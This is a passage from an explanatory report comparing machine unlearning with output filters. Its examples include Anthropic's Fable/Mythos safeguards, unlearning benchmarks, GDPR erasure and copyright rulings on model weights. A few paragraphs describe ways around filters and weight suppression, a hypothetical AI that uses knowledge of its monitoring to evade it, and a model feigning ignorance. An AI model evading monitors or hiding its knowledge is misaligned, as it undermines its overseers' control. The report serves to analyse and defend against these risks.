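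TOFU is a case of this kind. The retrained model has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten questions, because the dataset's style makes the answers partly guessable, while its loss on entirely new questions is about 8. A test that requires the forgotten facts to look new rejects every candidate, and would reject even one that imitated the retrained model perfectly.

### Facts that a developer can forget by going back

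TOFU and many similar benchmarks test facts learned in fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues prove that a model can forget such facts without losing any other knowledge, because the developer can reload the weights from before the fine-tuning. No such earlier version exists for knowledge from pretraining. In that case, under assumptions about how knowledge scores respond to changes in the weights, Chew and colleagues show that forgetting must reduce some other knowledge, and that the minimum reduction grows with how much the model has to forget.

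The first half of the proof is almost obvious, but it casts doubt on many reported successes. Most unlearning methods work roughly by running fine-tuning backwards, so they may do well on these benchmarks because the knowledge being removed was recently added by fine-tuning. In Chew and colleagues' experiments with NPO, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

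The proof doesn't cover cases where the fine-tuning also taught the model things it should keep. Restoring the weights from before TOFU would make the model forget all the authors, not only the chosen ones. Yang and Yeung taught their two sets of facts together for this reason. They found that reverting raised the loss on the facts to keep to 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference model. So a fine-tuning benchmark is harder to cheat if the retain set comes from the same fine-tuning.

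### Which claims need more than outputs

Output tests are most conclusive when a system fails them. If the system gives Susan's number to someone who didn't supply it, and a retrained model would have had no source for it, the system has not unlearned the number. Passing is weaker evidence, and how much it supports depends on the claim being tested.

A developer doesn't need a retrained model to claim non-disclosure. The tester should question the whole system, including the filter, in many phrasings and formats. Each reply should be judged by whether it reveals the content, rather than by how many words it shares with an old answer. The result applies only to questions similar to those tested.

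Weak unlearning means that a system's outputs resemble those of a model retrained without the forgotten data, so the tester needs a retrained model or a stated substitute. Several retrained models are preferable because they show how much such models vary. The comparison has to include new phrasings of the prompts and penalise a system for deviating from the reference in either direction.

Outputs alone cannot establish that knowledge was removed, because a penalty on a few logits can produce the same outputs with the knowledge still in place. To test for removal, testers need the weights so that they can try to bring the knowledge back. To check a claim that the developer deleted particular records, an auditor also needs the training log, and may have to check the deletion procedure itself because a developer can forge a log.

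## Whether hidden knowledge matters when the weights are out of reach

In arguing for guardrails, Thaker and colleagues assume that users are honest but curious and see only a system's answers. For such users, knowledge hidden in the weights makes little difference as long as the filter works. But some people can access the weights or have a model trained further, and a company can turn off its filter for chosen customers.

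### One model under two names

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the release's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable "has the same underlying model weights" as Mythos. Anthropic made Fable available to anyone but gave Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards, only to vetted partners that defend important software.

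Fable's safeguard against hacking has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This is more than an output filter because it also reads activations, but it is still a guardrail because it leaves the weights unchanged. When the safeguard blocks a conversation in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

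One test in the system card measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With safeguards off, Mythos completed an average of 10.75 out of 16 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concludes that Fable performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Without the notices, someone who saw only Fable's answers could easily think it lacked Mythos's hacking skills.

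A later test shows the effect of the safeguards more directly. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that blocks fewer requests from verified security professionals. "Defense Access" covers work such as analysing malware, while "Red Team Access" adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed at each level of access. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation.

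| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model's success rate without any safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

The filter controls who can use the capability without removing it from the model. On the same day, a provider can block one customer from using the capability and allow another to use it, with the same model. Non-disclosure can vary between customers in this way because it concerns what a particular user can get from a system. Strong unlearning can't, because it depends on whether the model's weights match the retrained model's, which is the same for every customer.

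### Who can get past the filter

Shankar and colleagues observe that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read outputs. They think this assumption understates the threat in most real deployments. The table compares five kinds of access. "Suppression in the weights" means fine-tuning that makes an answer less likely but leaves the knowledge recoverable.

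| Kind of access | Filter | Suppression in the weights | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Holds against most users | Holds against most users | Holds unless the user supplies the information |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Holds if the company keeps it on | Often fails | Holds unless the training examples supply the information |
| Insider who can run the model directly | Absent | Holds if the insider can't train the model | Holds, but the data may exist elsewhere |
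| Stolen weights | Absent | Often fails after a little training | Holds until the thief teaches the model again |
| Openly released weights | Optional | Often fails after a little training | Holds until someone teaches the model again |

When people can reach a model only through chat, a filter and suppression in the weights both protect reasonably well against casual questions. Neither is reliable against someone who keeps trying, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. Shankar and colleagues add that an attacker who planted a backdoor in the training data already knows the trigger, so needs only chat access.

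A competitor with chat access can also train its own model on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has a classifier for this too, because the competitor could release the copy without safeguards. But the competitor never receives the answers that a filter blocks. If large commercial models behave like the small ones that Lee and colleagues distilled, a filter can keep a specific skill out of the copy even though the original still has it.

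Some companies fine-tune a private copy of a model on a customer's examples, then let the customer query the copy without receiving its weights. This can undo much of the suppression in the weights, since a few examples sometimes bring the knowledge back, as they did with Zephyr-7B. A filter on the text of the answers doesn't depend on the weights, so it can still work on the altered copy. A probe that reads activations may need adjusting, because the training has changed them. When a company offers this service, an unchanged model with a filter may therefore be safer than a model fine-tuned to suppress the knowledge but left unfiltered.

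**Insiders.** An engineer who can run the model directly can avoid the customers' filter. Training the model to refuse may not stop insiders either, because developers often need a version that doesn't refuse. For its biology tests, Anthropic gave internal and outside experts an early "helpful-only" version of Mythos without the usual training against harmful requests. Anthropic expected this version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished model, though it did not compare them directly.

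Removing Susan's phone number from the weights protects it from an insider only if the insider can't find it elsewhere. An employee who can read the original training data, or the list of strings that a filter blocks, can get the number without the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights has no reason to run its output filter, and Anthropic does not assume that Mythos's weights are out of reach. Its system card says that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It adds that Anthropic doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

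How much removal would help depends on whether a thief could find the removed information elsewhere. A thief who doesn't know Susan's number can't teach it to the model, but knowledge about viruses is in textbooks and journals, so a thief with enough computing power could train the model on it again. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without threat-related texts resisted a good deal of such training. A well-funded state might be willing to do more, so removing public knowledge delays relearning but may not prevent it.

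**Openly released weights.** When a developer publishes the weights, everyone has the same access as someone who stole them, and the developer can't take the copies back. It can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone can run the model without it. A later fix reaches only people who choose to download the new version. Anything the developer wants to keep out of the model therefore has to be gone before release.

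### The safety argument for removal

A filter has to detect every dangerous exchange, including ones its developer never imagined. But if a fact isn't in the weights and can't be inferred from what is in them, no wording of the question will get the model to produce it.

Hidden knowledge could also matter if a future AI system pursued goals its developers did not intend, which some safety researchers worry about. A filter between a model and its users is designed to stop dangerous users. It does much less against a dangerous model that is already working inside the company with access to its computers. Such a model might use its knowledge without ever writing it in an answer. Removing certain facts, such as how the company monitors it, would make it harder for the model to do harm.

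A capable model might work out some of the missing facts, but that would take a lot of reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, so a monitor might notice. A model that already knows the facts doesn't have to reason its way to them, so the monitor might see nothing. Removal is therefore useful even when it only forces the model to reason in writing. This advantage will shrink if the written reasoning becomes harder to follow, and Anthropic reports that Mythos's reasoning is already somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

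Developers can also check whether knowledge has been removed more reliably than they can check a model's intentions. A model might pretend not to know something when asked, but a relearning test makes this hard to keep up because it trains the model to answer correctly.

These arguments favor removing the knowledge from the weights, but Deeb and Roger found that current methods rarely do this for facts learned in pretraining. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data works better, but the developer must decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training begins. Trials on small models may not show what a large model can infer from the remaining data.

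### Dangerous ability from harmless knowledge

Removal works best for isolated facts. Much of what makes a model dangerous is skill built from ordinary knowledge, and it is unclear what the forget set for such a skill should contain.

Anthropic's launch announcement gives an example from gene therapy, which can use small viruses called AAVs to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic warns that the same capability could help someone design dangerous viruses. No set of training examples teaches this task, so there is nothing obvious to delete. Removing the skill might require removing much of the models' general knowledge of biology and their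 ability to reason about it.

Removing the skill would also remove its beneficial uses. In another exercise from the system card, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours. Six teams are too few to establish much about how specialists compare with non-specialists, but the exercise shows what a developer might lose by removing biological knowledge that attackers could also use.

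The same problem is clearer in computer security, where finding a flaw is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. A developer could stop a model from writing attacks in Python by removing its knowledge of the language, but the model could then no longer write or repair Python programs.

The problem will probably get worse as models get better at reasoning, because they will be able to reconstruct more from what the developer left in. The developer will then have to remove more for the same protection. Some of the abilities a model needs to be dangerous, such as planning and general reasoning, also make it useful, and no developer will want to remove those.

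Filters have this difficulty too, because they must judge whether a request is dangerous when the same knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones, rather than trying to separate dangerous biology requests precisely. But it could change this routing later without retraining Fable.

### What a reversible filter allows

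Anthropic soon had to tighten a filter. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

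Other changes relaxed the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. With the next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company began letting users look for software flaws but still blocked them from developing exploits. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the weights, it would have had to teach the model that knowledge again before relaxing the rules.

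A developer can also filter outputs differently for different users. Anthropic planned to give some biologists access to Fable without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. A developer that removed the knowledge instead would need four versions of the model to cover every combination of those two areas, and eight if it added a third.

Defenders have already used the knowledge that Fable's filter hides. Help Net Security reports that from April to July 2026 Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws. By October, Anthropic had itself found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. These figures are a rough guide because they come from Anthropic and from a survey of only some of the partners. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic describes a product that lets business customers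 have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs.

OpenAI has a similar programme. In one of its published examples, someone asks GPT-5.5 to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw. By default, the system flags the conversation or offers help with defence instead, but it carries out the request for a verified user.

These arrangements give the companies a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Their decisions depend on checking who the customers are, because a request often doesn't reveal what someone intends to do with the answer. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier, and individual researchers can't currently apply for Red Team Access.

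The companies also have to keep watching how people use the models. When Anthropic launched Fable and Mythos, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect new ways around the safeguards. It later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without this storage while it prepared a system that would keep the records on customer-controlled computers. If the dangerous capability were no longer in the weights, Anthropic would have much less reason to keep such records.

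## What privacy and copyright law ask for: erasure or non-disclosure

A company that controls access to its model can choose between removing information and hiding it, unless the law requires one or the other. Under European privacy law, a person could demand that a developer erase their phone number. A songwriter could ask a court to stop a chatbot from copying her lyrics. In both cases, whether an output filter would be enough depends largely on whether the model's weights count as containing the data, which the law has not settled.

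### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The article has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some kinds of research.

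The duty is clearest for stored training data. If the developer keeps a copy of a web page with Susan's number on it, and no exception applies, it has to delete the number from that copy. A filter on the chatbot leaves the copy unchanged, so it can't satisfy this part of the duty. The developer may still struggle to find everything it should delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should also cover family photos, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

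It is much less clear whether Article 17 also applies to a model's weights. Unlearning researchers often assume that it does, but Bogen and colleagues say the question is "still very much up for debate". They think it would probably be extreme to read the article as requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request, because the model also learned from data about thousands of other people.

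If the weights don't count as Susan's personal data, the developer can delete her record from the training data, keep the model, and use a filter to control what the chatbot says about her. If they do count, the filter leaves her data in the weights, so the developer would have to change or replace the model, or show that an exception applies.

Legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that output suppression and approximate retraining often lack the precision to satisfy Article 17 fully. They recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, and filters and prompts for everyday safety. Courts have not adopted this view as a rule.

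*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely retrain models or edit their weights to unlearn data, and that most used suppression filters instead. If Article 17 does apply to model weights, many developers may therefore be failing to comply with it.

For some privacy problems, though, a filter is the better remedy. When a model infers a patient's health from the records of similar patients, she may have no record left to delete, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that output suppression may be more appropriate. But if the system has saved its inference as a new record about her, the developer may have to delete that too.

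### Removing a search result but not the page

The best legal precedent for a filter is a search engine case, *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts, and years later a Google search for his name still returned them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in his position could require Google to remove such links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online.

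This remedy works much like a filter. Google changed its results for searches of his name, but the newspaper's pages stayed up. Anyone could still find them on the newspaper's site or, in principle, by searching for something other than his name.

In 2019 the same court ruled that Google had to remove such links from the versions of its search engine for all EU member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. Bogen and colleagues point out that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. They consider output suppression the closest match to this version of the right to be forgotten.

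These rulings settle the law for search engines, but they extend to language models only by an imperfect analogy. The newspaper was a separate publisher with its own right to keep the notices online. A chatbot's developer usually chose the training data, trained the model and runs the service, so no independent publisher has a claim to keep the information. The rulings therefore support filtering as a way to control what users see, but they don't show that the developer may keep Susan's number in the weights.

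Bogen and colleagues suggest that a filter wouldn't have to be perfect. They expect that regulators would ask whether a developer had made a reasonable or proportionate effort, and would judge this partly by how hard it was for testers to extract the hidden information. The standard they predict is more lenient than any of the mathematical definitions of unlearning, which don't take effort into account.

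### When a model counts as holding personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, addressed the question of the weights in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024* rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

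- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, through queries.

Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion guides them, but the courts ultimately decide how to interpret the GDPR.

Suppose a filter blocks every attempt to get Susan's number from the chatbot. This helps with the second condition for people whose only access to the model is through the chatbot. It doesn't help with the first, so the developer's protection of the weights also matters. A model fine-tuned to suppress the number might also fail if a little more training would bring the number back.

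Under this test, a filter is relevant evidence but is unlikely to make a model anonymous by itself. According to the opinion, a filter can also help a developer that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data. The developer has to weigh those interests against the interests of the people concerned, and a filter can reduce the harm to those people. But if the developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority may be able to order it to erase the training data or the model.

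The Board has therefore rejected a blanket exemption for model weights without deciding that every model contains personal data. Its opinion also does not specify how much a developer must do to honour one person's request for erasure.

### Blocking a false answer or correcting it

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test the difference between blocking an answer and correcting it. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for noyb's founder, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it couldn't correct such data, only block certain prompts.

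The second complaint concerns a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian authority under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

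A filter can stop a false statement from reaching users, but it doesn't replace the statement with a true one. Someone who asks for the founder's birthday gets no answer, and a filter triggered by his name may also block accurate answers about him. A lawyer for noyb told the news agency AFP that people have a right to have inaccurate data "changed to reflect the truth".

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer because it had begun to search the internet. But noyb says the false information remains in the system, according to Dawn (2025). The dispute is therefore partly about whether a false answer that users no longer see still counts as inaccurate personal data.

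It is unclear what OpenAI would have to correct inside the model. Heise describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT portrayed a long-serving court reporter as a criminal because it had confused him with the people in the cases he covered. Every article about those cases could have been accurate, so there may have been no false record in the training data to delete. Removing everything about Holmen from the training data might not help either, since a retrained model can still generate a false story about him.

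Removal is therefore no more certain than filtering to make a chatbot accurate. If the authorities look only at what users see, OpenAI might comply by blocking the false claim or giving the system a reliable source. If they treat the model's tendency to produce the story as itself inaccurate data, OpenAI would have to change the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by October 2026.

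### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright law raises a similar question about the weights, and courts in Munich and London answered it differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI after GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. They used custom chatbots with web search turned off, and ChatGPT still produced recognisable but altered versions of the lyrics.

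The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its language models without GEMA's consent. It separately forbids OpenAI to reproduce them, or make them available to the public, in its chatbot's outputs. OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of either prohibition.

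According to the published headnotes, which editors rather than judges wrote, a model reproduces a text if the text is physically fixed in it and someone can make it perceptible, even indirectly. Nobody has to locate the lyrics in a separate file or a particular group of weights. A court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the model's output for a simple prompt. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare the training data, not copies that end up in the model.

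In the London case, Getty Images accused Stability AI of taking 12 million images from its website to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about copying during training and about the generator's outputs. It still claimed secondary infringement, arguing that offering Stable Diffusion in Britain amounted to importing unlawful copies of its photographs.

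The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible for this purpose (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images over copyright*).

| | *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich | *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London |
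|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Do the weights contain a copy? | Yes, of the memorised lyrics | No |
| Outputs | OpenAI infringed copyright | Getty dropped the claim |
| Copying during training | Preparing the data can be lawful, but storing the lyrics in the model is not | Getty dropped the claim |
| Appeal | To the higher court in Munich | To the Court of Appeal |

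The Munich and London rulings conflict less directly than The Decoder suggests in describing them as opposite positions on model weights, because the courts had different evidence and different legal questions. GEMA had shown that simple prompts brought out particular lyrics, and the Munich court applied the German right of reproduction. The London judge had to decide whether a model was an "infringing copy" under a British rule about imports. One model can memorise a famous song while another keeps only general patterns from a photograph.

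### Why the answer decides what a filter can do

If OpenAI installed a filter that stopped every user from getting the nine lyrics, it would satisfy the Munich court's order about outputs but not its order about the model, which would still contain the lyrics. OpenAI could comply with both orders by buying a licence or replacing the model with one that had not memorised the lyrics. In the London court's view, the weights contain no copy to remove, so a perfect filter could be a full remedy for running the model in Britain. Any unlawful copying during training would be a separate matter.

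In the Munich case, OpenAI argued that unlearning a particular text is impossible with current research. The court made no such finding. GEMA replied that OpenAI could train a model on properly deduplicated data or pay for licences. If OpenAI is right about unlearning and its appeal fails, it cannot repair an existing model by running an unlearning method on the lyrics.

The headnotes leave open whether lyrics that reappear only after further training still legally count as indirectly perceptible. That would depend on how much effort the law allows to extract them.

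A filter could also hide the evidence. GEMA showed that the lyrics were in the model by getting the chatbot to produce them. With a perfect filter, the lyrics would still have been in the model, but GEMA would have needed access to the weights or the model's probabilities to prove it. On the Munich court's reasoning, OpenAI would still have been breaking the law, but rights holders would have found the violation much harder to discover.

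Getty says it dropped its claim about outputs because Stability agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. A block can therefore settle a dispute even when no court has ruled that it is enough. This one filtered inputs, and the commentary doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

Both rulings could still change. OpenAI has appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve.

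In its ruling on permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court called the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel and important question on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The case was due to go before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the judges decided that a model can be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even when it stores no pictures, a filter would not be a full remedy in Britain either. Removing memorised pictures might not be enough, and the developer might have to retrain the model.

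In July 2026 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. According to the court's press release, which DATEV republished, two versions of Suno's model contained six well-known pieces of music in reproducible form. The court again held that this was unlawful reproduction. That judgment isn't final either.

### Outputs and training copies in American law

Bogen and colleagues separate two questions in US copyright law that a filter affects differently: whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and whether the developer was allowed to copy the work for training. They set aside whether the weights are themselves a copy.

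A filter can reduce the number of similar outputs, but no formula determines what counts as substantially similar. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem for one work but not another. A filter that reliably blocks one picture of Mickey Mouse may let through another that also infringes. A stricter filter may block parodies, which the law often allows. A court could still accept a filter as a reasonable remedy if tests showed it worked well enough.

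A filter can't undo the copies a developer made for training. Those copies may be lawful under fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. Adding a filter to such a service later would not change how the company had trained it.

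Yet a model's outputs can affect whether training it was fair use. In *Kadrey*, which authors brought against Meta, an expert could not get the Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The court treated memorisation as relevant to market harm and did not analyse the weights as copies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In *Bartz*, which authors brought against Anthropic, the court noted in 2025 that the company filtered its public chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authors did not claim that users had received infringing copies.

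The Munich court relied on this difference when it applied American law to the copies Suno had made in the United States. It held that the copies were not fair use because recognisable versions of the songs appeared in the outputs, which had not happened with the books in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. On this reasoning, a filter that worked from the start might help a developer defend its training copies, even though it removes nothing from the weights.

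A developer accused of copying an artist might retrain its model without her work, show that the new model still draws similar pictures, and argue that her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining training data might include other copies of her pictures, or other people's works based on them. The artist also could not prove copying just by showing that the retrained model draws something different, because two models can differ even after training on the same data.

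### A filter has to store what it hides

The description a filter keeps of what it blocks may fall under the same law as the information it hides. In late 2024, for example, ChatGPT would not say certain names, including Brian Hood's, and OpenAI had to keep his name in its filter to block it. A company that uses a filter to honour a request to be forgotten has to keep a record of the person for as long as it uses the filter.

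Many people also share a name, so blocking "David Mayer" affects everyone called David Mayer. To block only one of them, the filter would need more information about him, such as his town, employer or date of birth. The company may therefore have to keep more personal data about someone to protect him more precisely.

The GDPR doesn't necessarily forbid this. Article 17 exempts data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, and a developer could argue that it needs its block list for that reason. It could also protect the list by storing hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the text, instead of the text. The filter would hash each phone number in a draft and look for a match. But a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so if the developer used an ordinary hash, anyone who stole the list could find Susan's number.

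Filtering lyrics raises a similar problem under copyright law. A filter that compares drafts with the nine songs needs access to their text, and keeping that text may require a licence or an exception. Storing hashes instead works better for lyrics than for phone numbers because a line of ten words is much harder to guess. But changing a single word changes the hash, and the Munich court's order also covers altered versions of the lyrics. A filter that stored only hashes of whole lines would therefore miss some of the outputs it had to block.
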